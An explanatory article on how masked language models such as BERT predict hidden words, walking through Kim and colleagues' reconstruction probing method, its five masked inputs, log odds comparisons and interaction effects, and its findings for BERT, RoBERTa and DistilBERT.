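# How a masked language model's word predictions divide into word frequency, word identity, position and context

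## What a masked language model receives and predicts

A masked language model is a neural network trained to predict hidden words in a text from the visible words on both sides. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented the best-known model of this kind, built at Google. The model's training task is based on the cloze test, a fill-in-the-gap exercise that Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. The large language models behind chatbots predict the next word from the words before it, which lets them write. Masked language models are seldom used for writing. For each input word, they produce a vector (a list of numbers) that other software can classify or compare.

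In 2025 and 2026, masked language models, also known as masked encoders, still do much of the routine work of language processing. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) lists classification, name recognition, re-ranking search results, and the embedding models that find documents for a chatbot to use. *NeoMME* (2026) names ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT as updated masked encoders, and cites a matched comparison in which encoders did better at classification and retrieval, while next-word models did better at generation. *UltraBERT* (2026) notes, however, that encoders have developed more slowly than next-word models.

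### From a sentence to a list of probabilities

Devlin and colleagues explain their training task with the sentence "my dog is hairy". Suppose "hairy" is the word to hide. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. Common words stay whole, while "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. The tokenizer also adds a special classification token at the start and a separator token at the end. The special token [MASK] then replaces "hairy", which is called the target token. The model receives these six tokens and is trained to give "hairy" a high probability at the fifth position.

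Each token enters the model as a sum of three vectors, which Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write as

e = x + e_pos + e_seg.

The first term, x, is the static embedding, a vector that the model looks up for the token and that is the same in every sentence. The second is the position embedding, a learned vector for the token's place in the sequence. The third, the segment embedding, marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two text passages, because BERT was also trained to judge whether one passage follows another. In the smaller version, BERT-base, each of these vectors has 768 numbers. If they had only two, a static embedding of (0.2, −0.5), a position embedding of (0.1, 0.3) and a segment embedding of (0.0, 0.1) would add up to an input vector of (0.3, −0.1).

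[MASK] has a static embedding like any other token, so two masked positions in the same passage start with vectors that differ only in their position embeddings.

The input vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. Each layer consists of an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer. The vector for a token position after a given layer is called that position's hidden state.

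Attention is the step that moves information between positions. The attention sublayer computes three vectors from each position's vector, called a query, a key and a value. To update the [MASK] position, it multiplies that position's query with the key from every position, scales the results, and turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The update is the weighted average of all the value vectors. If "dog" gets a weight of 0.6, its value vector makes up most of what the [MASK] position receives. BERT-base runs 12 of these computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that a masked language model uses the same formula as a next-word model, but without the block on positions to the right. Attention does not itself account for word order, so without position embeddings or a substitute, "dog" would contribute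 the same whether it stood two places to the left of [MASK] or ten places to the right.

The feed-forward sublayer applies the same small network to each position separately, widening the vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers and then narrowing it back to 768. It can therefore transform what attention has gathered but cannot take information from other tokens. After each of the two sublayers, the model adds the sublayer's input to its output and rescales the sum. Because of this addition, traces of a token's original static and position embeddings can survive to the final layer.

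Contextualisation is the change that other tokens cause in a token's hidden state as it passes through the model's layers. The word "mouse" has the same static embedding in a sentence about a rodent as in one about a computer, but its hidden states in the two sentences diverge. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a 2019 experiment by Coenen and colleagues in which BERT's vectors for "die" formed separate clusters for the verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article. A simple classifier that picked the nearest known word sense also became more accurate with each layer.

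The last part of the model, the prediction head, turns a hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Jurafsky and Martin's outline, it multiplies the final hidden state at the masked position by the static embedding of each vocabulary token, which gives one score per token. BERT's own head also adds a bias to each score, a number that depends on the token but not on the sentence. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2 for "hairy", 1 for "brown" and 0 for "the", the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

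The head receives only the hidden state at the masked position, so any information it uses from "my", "dog" and "is" must already have reached that position through attention. In *Reconstruction Probing*, Kim, Khilnani and colleagues (2023) infer from this that training pushes each final hidden state to hold information about the other tokens and its own position, to the extent that this helps to identify the token.

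If a sentence has several gaps, the model fills each one independently. In Xiao and Zhu's example, "The [MASK] bird catches the [MASK]", the probability of "early" in the first gap does not depend on whether "worm" or "fish" goes into the second.

### The training recipe

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They randomly selected 15% of the tokens in each training sequence as targets. They replaced 80% of these targets with [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. When "hairy" was the target in "my dog is hairy", the input usually became "my dog is [MASK]", but it sometimes became "my dog is apple" or stayed the same. The model had to predict "hairy" in all three cases. Out of 1,000 tokens, on average 120 became [MASK], 15 became random tokens, and 865 stayed unchanged, including 15 targets.

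The other 20% of targets are left unchanged or replaced with random tokens because [MASK] never occurs when people later use the model on real text. The model cannot tell which visible tokens are targets or which are wrong, so it has to keep a usable representation of every token. Jurafsky and Martin describe drawing the random tokens in proportion to word frequency, while Devlin and colleagues specify only a random token. This difference matters for questions about frequency because a proportional draw produces mostly common words and an even draw mostly rare ones.

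Training then adjusts all the weights to lower the loss. For each target, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and these values are averaged over the targets. A probability of 0.67 for "hairy" gives a loss of 0.40, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. Learning word frequencies lowers the loss even without context. A model that received no context would minimize its loss by giving each token a probability equal to its share of the targets.

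Ordinary sentences with one gap resemble BERT's training inputs, but many analytical experiments use inputs that do not, such as a sequence made up entirely of [MASK] or one with a single visible token. Such inputs practically never arose in training, where sequences had 128 or 512 tokens and about 12% of tokens were masked. An ablation (an experiment that removes one ingredient to see what changes) by Devlin and colleagues suggests that a mismatch of this general sort can matter. They trained one version of BERT with [MASK] in place of every target, then tested it on text without any [MASK]. When they continued training the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy was 84.3%, against 84.2% for the standard recipe. When they instead froze the weights and used the hidden states to recognise names, the score was 94.0, against 94.9 for the standard recipe. This loss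 is modest, and it came from text with too few masks rather than too many. But experiments on a finished BERT also freeze its weights, so the model cannot adapt to unusual inputs.

To save computation, Devlin and colleagues trained on sequences of 128 tokens for the first 90% of steps and 512 tokens for the rest, so the position embeddings for positions beyond 128 received far less training. Later models have also changed the masking rate, which now ranges from 15% to 30% according to *ModernELECTRA*.

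### Odds, log odds and Kullback–Leibler divergence

A probability of 0.2 for "hairy" means that the model assigns one fifth of the total probability to that token. The odds are the probability of the token divided by the probability of all other tokens, p/(1 − p), here 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here −1.39. They are zero when the probability is one half and negative when it is lower.

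Log odds are useful because most tokens in a vocabulary of 30,000 have tiny probabilities. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles a word's probability, whereas a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 increases it by only 2%, although both add 0.01. In log odds, the first rise is 0.70 and the second is 0.04. However, a large gain in log odds may still leave the target word far too improbable to be the model's top prediction.

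Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two whole probability distributions, p and q, whereas log odds describe one token at a time. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens. Suppose that the vocabulary held only "hairy" and "brown", and that the model gave them 0.9 and 0.1 with the word "dog" visible but 0.5 each with "dog" hidden. The divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so their order matters. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Divergence also reflects changes among the wrong answers. If hiding a word moved probability from "brown" to "black" in a larger vocabulary, the log odds of "hairy" would not change, but the divergence would rise above zero.

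### Four contributions to one guess

A masked language model could correctly predict "the" as the hidden word in "[MASK] dog is hairy" for several reasons. One is the lexical prior, the probability that the model gives a token when it receives no other word and no position; "the" is so common that it would be a decent guess anywhere. Another is the static embedding of "dog", a noun that often follows "the". Position may help, since English sentences often open with "the". The prediction may also depend on contextualisation, if the layers have combined "dog" with "is" to represent a singular subject that lacks an article.

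Accuracy is the share of gaps in which the model ranks the correct token first, and a correct prediction counts the same in all four cases. Accuracy also stays the same unless the top-ranked token changes, so it doesn't reflect a piece of context that raises the target's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 if another token stands at 0.3. Perplexity, which is computed from the average loss, does reflect such changes, but it doesn't distinguish the four cases either. In Devlin and colleagues' tests on unseen text, a 3-layer model had a perplexity of 5.84 and the 12-layer BERT-base had one of 3.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.25 for the correct token. Depth evidently helped, but these figures don't show whether the deeper model drew more from the combination of words or made better use of individual neighbours.

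Another of their results comes closer to separating out the contribution of context. They froze BERT-base and trained a name recogniser on its vectors. The recogniser scored 91.0 with vectors from the input layer and 96.1 with those from the last four layers together, so most of the performance was available before any BERT layer had combined information from different words. However, the recogniser was itself a network that read the sentence in both directions, so it could supply some of the missing context. Recognising names is also a different task from predicting hidden words.

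To divide up the predictions, researchers have to withhold one ingredient at a time and measure how the probabilities change. Kim and colleagues do this by comparing inputs that differ in a single respect, such as whether position embeddings are present. The four contributions still may not add up to a fixed total. For example, the position of a gap may affect the predictions little in an otherwise empty sequence, but a good deal once "dog" is visible and the model can locate the gap directly in front of it. The measured contribution of position can therefore depend on whether the experimenter adds it before or after the words.

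## Reconstruction probing: five inputs and one score

Kim and colleagues designed reconstruction probing to measure how much one token's hidden state helps a masked language model predict the other tokens in the same sentence. They replace every token of a sentence with [MASK], reveal one token in varying detail, and record how the probabilities of the original tokens change. The revealed token is the source token, and each masked token is a target in turn.

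Earlier experiments often trained a separate classifier on hidden states to predict, for example, the part of speech of a neighbouring word. A good score could then come from information in the hidden states or from what the classifier had learned. Kim and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using the model's own prediction head without further training. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) describes a later method with a similar aim. A trained linear layer combines one token's hidden states from all layers, and a model predicts the preceding text from the result. A low loss indicates that the token's hidden states contain much of the preceding text, but the loss also depends on how well the linear layer was trained.

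Kim and colleagues took 10,000 sentences from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They left out telephone and face-to-face conversations, which are less typical of the models' training text, and used only the first sentence of each pair because crowd workers had written the second. They tested BERT-large (340 million parameters); RoBERTa-large (355 million), a version of BERT with a revised training recipe; and DistilBERT (66 million), a model trained to imitate BERT. Computing the probabilities took about three days of processor time per model. They also tried newer models but ran into gaps in the software library, such as the lack at the time of a working prediction head for DeBERTa.

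### The five inputs

The example is again "my dog is hairy", with "dog" as the source and "hairy" as the target. The later arithmetic uses the short codes in this table.

| Code | Input | Position embeddings | Hidden states of "dog" after the input layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | four [MASK] tokens | no | none, since "dog" is hidden |
| MP | four [MASK] tokens | yes | none, since "dog" is hidden |
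| S | "dog" and three [MASK] tokens | no | computed among the masks |
| SP | "dog" in second place, [MASK] elsewhere | yes | computed among the masks |
| C | "dog" in second place, [MASK] elsewhere | yes | copied from a run on the full sentence |

In M, the all-mask input without positions, four identical vectors enter the model. Attention averages identical value vectors, so the four hidden states stay identical through every layer, and the prediction head gives the same list of probabilities for every gap. Kim and colleagues use this list as the model's lexical prior, which they expect to reflect a general preference over the vocabulary, such as one based on word frequency in the training text.

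MP adds the position embeddings, so each gap can now get its own list. Kim and colleagues expect a gap's position to be weakly informative about its word. The position embeddings also reveal the length of the sentence. No word follows the fourth gap, so part of any gain for "hairy" may come from the cue that it is the last word.

In S, the model receives the static embedding of "dog" and three masks, with no position information. The three masks are again indistinguishable, so the model predicts the same probability distribution for each, and the probabilities of "my", "is" and "hairy" can't add up to more than 1. This input therefore measures which words tend to occur with "dog" anywhere in a sentence.

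A longer sentence can also weaken the influence of the revealed source token, even if the word is just as informative. Attention weights add up to 1, so the token shares that total with every mask. If "dog" gets three times as much weight as each mask, its weight is 3/6, or 0.5, among three masks but only 3/33, or about 0.09, among thirty.

SP restores the positions, so the model has "dog" in second place and a gap in fourth. This supplies the absolute position of each token and the direction and distance from the source to the target. C has the same visible word and positions as SP, but the hidden states of "dog" come from a run on the whole sentence.

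Kim and colleagues repeat this with each token as the source and every other token as a target, so a sentence of *n* tokens has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. M and MP take one run each, S and SP take *n* runs each, and C takes *n* runs plus the one on the full sentence. A sentence of 20 tokens therefore takes 63 runs and has 380 pairs. A source can also be part of a word. If the tokenizer splits "Buddy" into "Bud" and "##dy", revealing "Bud" leaves "##dy" among the targets.

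### How the transplant works

Input C uses a form of activation patching, in which researchers copy internal vectors from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the ordinary version with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one vector taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that vector was enough to produce the change.

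Kim and colleagues patch one token position at every layer:

1. They run the complete sentence "my dog is hairy" and store the hidden state of "dog" after each layer.
2. They start a second run in which "dog" is visible and every other token is [MASK].
3. After each layer of this second run, they discard the hidden state that the model has just computed for "dog" and insert the stored state from the same layer.
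4. At the end, they read off the probability of "hairy" at the fourth position, and the probabilities of the other targets at theirs.

The first layer of the second run works as in SP, because "dog" enters both inputs with the same static and position embeddings. The masked positions first use a transplanted state in the second layer. Replacing the state of "dog" after the last layer doesn't change the predictions, because the prediction head uses only the hidden state of the masked position it is filling. So 23 replacements can affect a prediction in each of the two 24-layer models, and five can in the 6-layer DistilBERT.

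If the researchers inserted the stored state only once, the state for "dog" would start to mix with the masks' states in the next layer and could lose some information from the real sentence. Inserting a stored state after every layer prevents this, so information flows only from "dog" to the masks.

The stored states were computed from the unmasked input, which includes the target. "Dog" could attend to "hairy" and keep a trace of it, which the transplant then carries to the input where the model has to predict "hairy". Input C therefore tests how much a token's hidden states record about its neighbours, including the target, and how much of this record the masked positions can use. It doesn't test how well the model predicts an unseen word from its context. Even with this information about the target, the model usually didn't rank it among its ten most probable tokens.

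A higher probability for "hairy" could come from information about "hairy" itself in the stored states of "dog". It could also come from information about "is", because a form of "to be" makes an adjective more likely to follow. The score is the same either way. A stricter version could store the states of "dog" from "my dog is [MASK]", so that the target can't influence them. Each target would then need its own set of stored states, which raises the number of runs for a 20-token sentence from 21 to 400. This version also wouldn't measure what Kim and colleagues want to know, which is what a token's representation contains about the words that actually surround it.

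### The log odds ratio and the six comparisons

To compare two inputs, Kim and colleagues take the target's probability q under the poorer input and p under the richer one, and compute the log odds ratio:

LOR(p, q) = ln [ (p / (1 − p)) / (q / (1 − q)) ]

The logarithm of a quotient is a difference, so the ratio equals the target's log odds under the richer input minus its log odds under the poorer one. A ratio of zero means no change, and a ratio of 1.61 means the odds have grown by a factor of *e*^1.61, or about 5. The ratio can also be negative, because adding an ingredient can make the target less probable.

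For small probabilities, the log odds ratio is almost the same as the plain logarithm of p/q, but the two differ greatly for probabilities near 1. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 has a log odds ratio of 2.40, while the logarithm of 0.99/0.90 is only 0.10. The log odds ratio is larger because it also reflects the nine-tenths drop in the remaining probability, from 0.10 to 0.01.

In an invented example, the model gives "hairy" a probability of 0.0001 in M, 0.0005 in MP, 0.0004 in S, 0.004 in SP and 0.0042 in C. The corresponding log odds are −9.21, −7.60, −7.82, −5.52 and −5.47. If each code stands for the log odds under that input, the six comparisons defined by Kim and colleagues have the following values.

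| Comparison | What it isolates | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| MP − M | position, with no word visible | 1.61 |
| S − M | identity of the source token, with no positions | 1.39 |
| SP − MP | identity of the source token, with positions present | 2.08 |
| SP − S | position, with the source token visible | 2.31 |
| C − SP | what the source token has gathered from the full sentence | 0.05 |
| C − M | the whole change from the lexical prior | 3.74 |

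The ratios add up along any path from M to C, because the intermediate terms cancel:

C − M = (MP − M) + (SP − MP) + (C − SP)

In the example, 1.61 + 2.08 + 0.05 = 3.74. The path through S also gives 3.74 before rounding. Differences in raw probability would also add up, but the fivefold rise from M to MP would then contribute only 0.0004.

Five inputs allow only four independent differences, so two of the six comparisons follow from the others. Kim and colleagues plot average results for five of the six and leave out S − M, which a reader can calculate as (MP − M) + (SP − MP) − (SP − S). This works if the averages are means over the same pairs, but generally not if they are medians.

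A mean log odds ratio may not match the change in any single target's odds. If one target's odds rise a hundredfold and another's stay the same, the mean is 2.30, which corresponds to a tenfold rise.

### Identity and position have no single split

M, MP, S and SP form a two-by-two design in which the source token is hidden or visible and the positions are absent or present. In the example, the total gain from M to SP is 3.69, but its division depends on whether position or identity is added first. Adding position first attributes 1.61 to position and 2.08 to identity, while adding identity first attributes 1.39 to identity and 2.31 to position. Whichever is added second therefore appears to contribute more in this example, although the five probabilities are the same.

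The gap between the two answers is the interaction:

I = (SP − S) − (MP − M) = SP − S − MP + M

The interaction here is 2.31 − 1.61 = 0.70. Rearranging the terms gives (SP − MP) − (S − M), so the contribution of identity, like that of position, grows by 0.70 when it is added second instead of first. Position alone multiplies the odds of "hairy" by about 5, and identity alone by about 4. If the two acted independently, together they would multiply the odds by 20. They actually multiply them by 40, and the extra factor of 2 is the interaction, since ln 2 is about 0.69.

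Some interaction is expected, because only SP contains the information that the gap is two places after "dog". If the model uses this relation between the two tokens, the interaction should be positive. A positive interaction doesn't prove that the model uses it, though, because the interaction term includes any departure from simple multiplication of the odds.

The interaction can also be negative when identity and position supply overlapping information. If position alone multiplies the odds of "the" by 5 and a neighbouring noun alone by 4, but both together multiply them by only 10, the interaction is ln(10/20), or −0.69. Whichever ingredient is added first then gets the larger share.

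Averaging the two paths would give 1.96 for position and 1.73 for identity. These averages are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for sharing a joint gain. Giving half of the interaction to each side is a reasonable convention, but the averages don't show whether position and identity depend on each other. Reporting both paths keeps that information.

The size of the interaction also depends on whether it is measured in log odds or raw probabilities. If SP gave "hairy" a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.004, the interaction in log odds would be practically zero, but in raw probabilities it would still be 0.0012, out of a total gain of 0.0019. "No interaction" in reconstruction probing means that the ingredients multiply the odds independently of each other, rather than adding fixed amounts of probability.

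The same problem also arises in patching generally. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of measuring how much a component, such as an attention head, matters to a model's output. One inserts the component's normal state into a run on an altered prompt, and the other inserts its altered state into a run on the normal prompt. They prove that the two results differ by an interaction term with the same form as I, which is the output when the component and the rest of the run are both normal, minus the two outputs when only one of them is normal, plus the output when neither is.

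They also measured how much this matters in practice. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on a task that requires the model to pick the right name, where the prompt was altered more heavily. Their explanation is that the interaction tends to grow with the distance between the normal and altered states, and vanishes if the rest of the model responds to the changes additively.

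Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings in GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, which predict the next word rather than a masked one. But replacing a [MASK] vector with a word's embedding, or leaving out position embeddings, is a large change compared with turning a singular into a plural, so their result gives a reason to expect interactions in reconstruction probing that are too large to ignore.

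Contextualisation, C − SP, always comes last in the order because the stored states also reflect the identity and position of "dog", so no input contains its context alone. If the static embedding and position of "dog" already make an adjective likely, and its stored states also record that an adjective follows, the overlap counts entirely towards identity and position. A value of 0.05 for C − SP therefore means that the recorded context added little to what the model could already predict from "dog" in second place. It doesn't measure how much the stored states contain about the sentence.

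### Contextualising the source and contextualising the mask

In S and SP, "static" refers only to the embedding with which "dog" enters the model. All the tokens then pass through every layer as usual, and the masked positions attend to "dog", which changes their hidden states. By the last layer, the hidden state in the fourth place is contextualised. It is built from a [MASK] embedding, a position and whatever the layers have drawn from the visible word and the other masks.

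If BERT had no layers, its prediction head would work directly on the input vectors. At the fourth position it would receive the embedding of [MASK] plus the position embedding, whether or not "dog" was visible two places earlier, so SP − MP would be zero for every target. All of the 2.08 that identity adds in the example therefore depends on attention carrying information from "dog" to the masked position. "Static" describes the form in which the source enters the model.

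C − SP measures contextualisation of the source, but not of the mask. Contextualising the mask means that the visible token changes the hidden state of the gap, which happens in S, SP and C. Contextualising the source means that the other words in the sentence change the hidden states of "dog", and only C includes those changes.

In SP, the hidden states of "dog" still change as they pass through the attention and feed-forward sublayers alongside three masks. C − SP thus compares "dog" processed among real words with "dog" processed among masks. Kim and colleagues describe this comparison as the effect of contextualisation through the layers beyond the input layer. It doesn't measure the layers' whole contribution, because the layers process "dog" in both cases.

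The same caution applies to their main conclusion, that the gains come largely from static and position embeddings at the input layer. It concerns which information about the source token is needed to fill the gaps, not how much the layers do to bring that information to a gap and turn it into a prediction.

None of the five inputs lets the model combine several visible words at the masked position. In ordinary use, a model filling "my dog is [MASK]" can attend directly to "my", "dog" and "is" and combine them there. In SP, only "dog" is available. In C, the other words can contribute only through their influence on the states of "dog". C − SP can therefore be small even if the model relies heavily on combinations of words when it reads a normal sentence.

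### Unfamiliar inputs

BERT's training inputs always included position embeddings. When MP improves on M, it may be because position carries information about the target, but it may also be because adding position embeddings makes the input vectors more like those the layers were trained on. The log odds ratio combines the two effects. The same applies to SP − S, so a large value for position could partly reflect how poorly the model performs when position embeddings are missing.

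All five inputs are almost entirely masked, which hardly ever happened in training. Subtracting one input's log odds from another's cancels the effect of the masking only if it shifts both by the same amount. If the model made poor use of a visible word among so many masks, the measured value for identity would be too low, and subtracting the log odds from an all-mask input wouldn't correct it.

The transplant also creates a mismatch, because the stored states of "dog" come from a sentence containing "my", "is" and "hairy", while the states at the other positions come from masks. In many cases, full contextualisation brought little or no benefit, and in the 2022 preprint Kim and colleagues suspected either the masks or the transplant. In the published article, they mention the transplant as one possible explanation and leave open whether the effect is real.

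Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate how such mismatches arise with a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that a model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. If a researcher combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), the result is (r, r). This point is about 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle, so the model never generates it.

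Each vector that Kim and colleagues transplant is a complete, natural state, but it is unusual for such a state to be combined with masked neighbours that had no part in forming it. Grant and colleagues didn't test this kind of transplant, but they found that states altered by three other common techniques diverged from natural ones. They consider such divergence harmless to claims about a model's behaviour if the later layers respond just as they would have without it. It can mislead if it activates pathways that normal inputs don't, because the expected output may then come from those pathways rather than the usual ones.

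They also propose an additional training objective that keeps altered states closer to natural ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that this objective shrinks the departures overall without targeting the harmful ones. In reconstruction probing, a C − SP near zero could mean either that the stored states contain little additional information about the target or that the masked positions can't use it in such an unusual setting.

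Kim and colleagues suggest that future experiments mask only the target and transplant the source into an otherwise visible sentence. This would be closer to the training task, but it would also change what the experiment measures. The visible words "my" and "is" could supply some of the same information as "dog", making the contribution of "dog" look smaller. By Vaidyanathan and colleagues' argument, a difference between the two designs' results wouldn't by itself show that the original result was noise.

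### Details that a repetition has to settle

Kim and colleagues released their code, but their article doesn't specify whether the inputs included the classification and separator tokens that normally stand at the start and end. Their diagrams show only words and masks. But they report that they kept the tokenization settings of the published models, whose tokenizers add both tokens by default, so the tokens may well have been present.

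Whether the special tokens are kept affects the lexical prior. Without them, M contains only identical vectors, and its list of probabilities is the same for a sentence of five tokens as for one of fifty. If they are kept, every gap can attend to them. All gaps in one sentence still get the same list, but the list can vary with sentence length, because two special tokens carry more weight among five masks than among fifty. The prior would then depend slightly on the sentence, although it is meant to be independent of it.

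Positions can also be removed in more than one way. Kim and colleagues write only that they don't add the position embeddings at the input layer. The obvious way is to replace them with zeros. Giving every token the same position embedding would make the positions just as indistinguishable, while keeping the input vectors more like those in training. The two methods could produce different values for M and S, and therefore for four of the six comparisons and the interaction.

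Newer encoders such as ModernBERT have no position embedding at the input to leave out. They encode position by rotating the query and key vectors inside the attention sublayers. To remove position, a researcher would have to switch off the rotation in every layer, which would change how attention works throughout the model.

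## What reconstruction probing found in BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT

Kim and colleagues scored every ordered pair of source and target tokens in 10,000 written sentences from MNLI, using bert-large-uncased, roberta-large and distilbert-base-uncased ("uncased" means that the tokenizer converts text to lowercase). In all three models, a visible source token generally made the target more probable than in the all-mask input without positions. The context that the source had gathered from its sentence added almost nothing to the score in BERT and mostly lowered it in the other two models.

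### How often the hidden word came back

Even with the contextualised source (input C), the target was among the ten most probable tokens in only 22.1% of cases for BERT, 7.9% for RoBERTa and 8.2% for DistilBERT. The stored states came from a sentence in which the target was visible, so the target could have ranked in the top ten far more often if the states had recorded neighbouring words exactly. Kim and colleagues conclude that the states contain more abstract information than the identities of neighbouring words. For example, the states of "dog" might record that an adjective follows without recording "hairy". In 2020, Klafka and Ettinger similarly found that trained classifiers often recovered features of neighbouring words more easily than the words themselves.

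A low rate shows only that the model didn't turn the identities into a prediction; the states may still contain them. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) describes a decoder trained to rebuild a text from the single vector that an embedding model computes for it. The decoder exactly recovered 66% of short texts from the question site Quora. This illustrates how much a purpose-built decoder can extract from one vector, but the result doesn't carry over to BERT's states for a single word, because embedding models represent whole texts.

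The percentages also look low beside a much simpler predictor, one that ignores the input and always lists the ten most common tokens. Nikkarinen, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Unigram Distribution*, restate Zipf's observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If that held exactly for a vocabulary of 30,000, the ten most common tokens would make up

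(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/30,000) = 2.93 / 10.89,

or 27% of the text. For RoBERTa's larger vocabulary of about 50,000, the share would be 26%. Real token counts depart from Zipf's law, so these are rough estimates. Still, the fixed list would apparently have done at least as well as BERT and about three times as well as RoBERTa or DistilBERT. The low rates may therefore say less about how abstract the states are than about how badly the models cope with inputs that are almost entirely masked.

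### Grammatical relations

Kim and colleagues expected a token's states to contain more information about the words it is grammatically tied to. They used an automatic parser to link each word to its head, the word it depends on. In "my dog is hairy", "my" depends on "dog", while "dog" and "hairy" both depend on "is". "My" and "dog" form a head pair. "My" and "is" form an ancestor pair, because "my" depends on "is" indirectly, through "dog". "Dog" and "hairy" count as unrelated, because neither depends on the other, even indirectly. Another group contains pieces of the same word, such as "Bud" and "##dy".

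These scores are C − M, the total change from the lexical prior to the contextualised source. In BERT, pieces of the same word gained most, followed by head pairs, ancestor pairs and unrelated pairs. In RoBERTa, pieces of the same word also gained most, followed by head pairs, but ancestor pairs gained no more than unrelated pairs. Ancestor pairs also gained no more than unrelated pairs in DistilBERT, and a source that was the target's head helped more than another piece of the same word. Whether the source stood above or below the target made no large or consistent difference in any model.

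Scores varied less predictably with the type of grammatical link. Pairs with a particle, such as "up" in "give up", and pairs that the parser labelled as roots had high scores in all three models. Otherwise, Kim and colleagues found no general trend across the labels.

Kim and colleagues looked more closely at function words, such as articles, prepositions and auxiliaries, and found that they generally had high scores when paired with the content words they accompany. Auxiliaries and their verbs, such as "is" and "sleeping", scored particularly high in all three models, perhaps because the form of one constrains the form of the other. Among these pairs, the score was always lowest for a word that introduces a clause and the verb of that clause, such as "that" and "ate" in "I think that the dog ate". They speculate that "that" may hold information about the whole clause, which leaves less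 about the verb.

They also predicted that a function word would help to predict its content word more than the content word would help to predict it. A function word carries little meaning of its own, but its vector has as many dimensions as any other, so it might have more room for information about its neighbours. BERT's results fit this prediction for every type of pair, RoBERTa's showed no consistent direction, and DistilBERT's mostly contradicted it. The contrast between BERT and DistilBERT is surprising because earlier work had recovered very similar syntactic trees from the two.

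### Distance

The scores also fell as the source and target moved apart. Kim and colleagues published these results as charts without the underlying numbers, so the figures here are estimates from the ranges of the axes. BERT's average score dropped from about 10 for adjacent tokens to about 7 for tokens at least 20 places apart, a twentyfold difference in odds. RoBERTa's dropped from about 2.5 to 0.75, and DistilBERT's from about 0.8 to zero. In all three models, scores fell most steeply between one and two places. After that, BERT's scores declined roughly in a straight line and the others' more gradually.

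The results were similar for distance along the grammatical links. BERT's scores fell with every additional link, while those of RoBERTa and DistilBERT rose slightly from seven links onwards. Few word pairs are that far apart, and the scores varied widely, so Kim and colleagues leave open whether the rise is real.

Masked diffusion models, which write text by starting from a row of masks and filling it in over several steps, show a related effect. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) reports that their predictions for a masked position tend to be sharper when it is close to visible tokens. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) tested this directly by giving a model a question followed by 128 masks and having it make all its predictions in one pass. Across 100 prompts, predictions were more specific at early positions and increasingly favoured common tokens, punctuation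 and the end-of-text marker at distant ones. A sharp prediction can be wrong, so sharpness is not the same measure as a rise in the target's probability, but both results suggest that a visible word has most influence nearby.

### A problem with comparing groups of pairs

Kim and colleagues also report that position embeddings helped more when the source and target were grammatically related, in BERT and RoBERTa but not in DistilBERT. The comparison they cite is MP − M, where every token is masked in both inputs, so the source's relation to the target can't affect the prediction. Any difference between related and unrelated pairs must come from differences in the targets and sentences that make up each group.

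Sentence length is one likely cause. A sentence of *n* words has *n* − 1 links between words and their heads, which give 2(*n* − 1) of its *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Direct links are thus 2/*n* of all pairs, or 20% in a sentence of ten words and 5% in one of forty. Long sentences dominate the unrelated group, and only sentences of at least 21 tokens can contain pairs 20 places apart. If position embeddings help less in long sentences, unrelated and distant pairs will have lower scores even if the source contributes nothing.

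This matters most for BERT, because positions make up most of its total score. Subtracting the log odds under MP from those under SP removes the problem, since both inputs have the same target in the same place. Kim and colleagues chart this difference by grammatical relation. It is generally positive in all three models, so revealing the source does help. They don't chart the difference by distance, so sentence length could account for part of BERT's fall from 10 to 7.

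### How the gain divides

The table gives the range of the axis labels in each of Kim and colleagues' charts by grammatical relation. The longest bar in each chart ends near the label farthest from zero, though it can extend slightly past it.

| Comparison | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, no word visible (MP − M) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 3 | −0.75 to 0 |
| Position, source visible (SP − S) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 4 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
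| Identity of the source, positions present (SP − MP) | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 1.5 |
| Contextualisation of the source (C − SP) | 0 to 0.1 | −2 to 0 | −0.6 to 0 |
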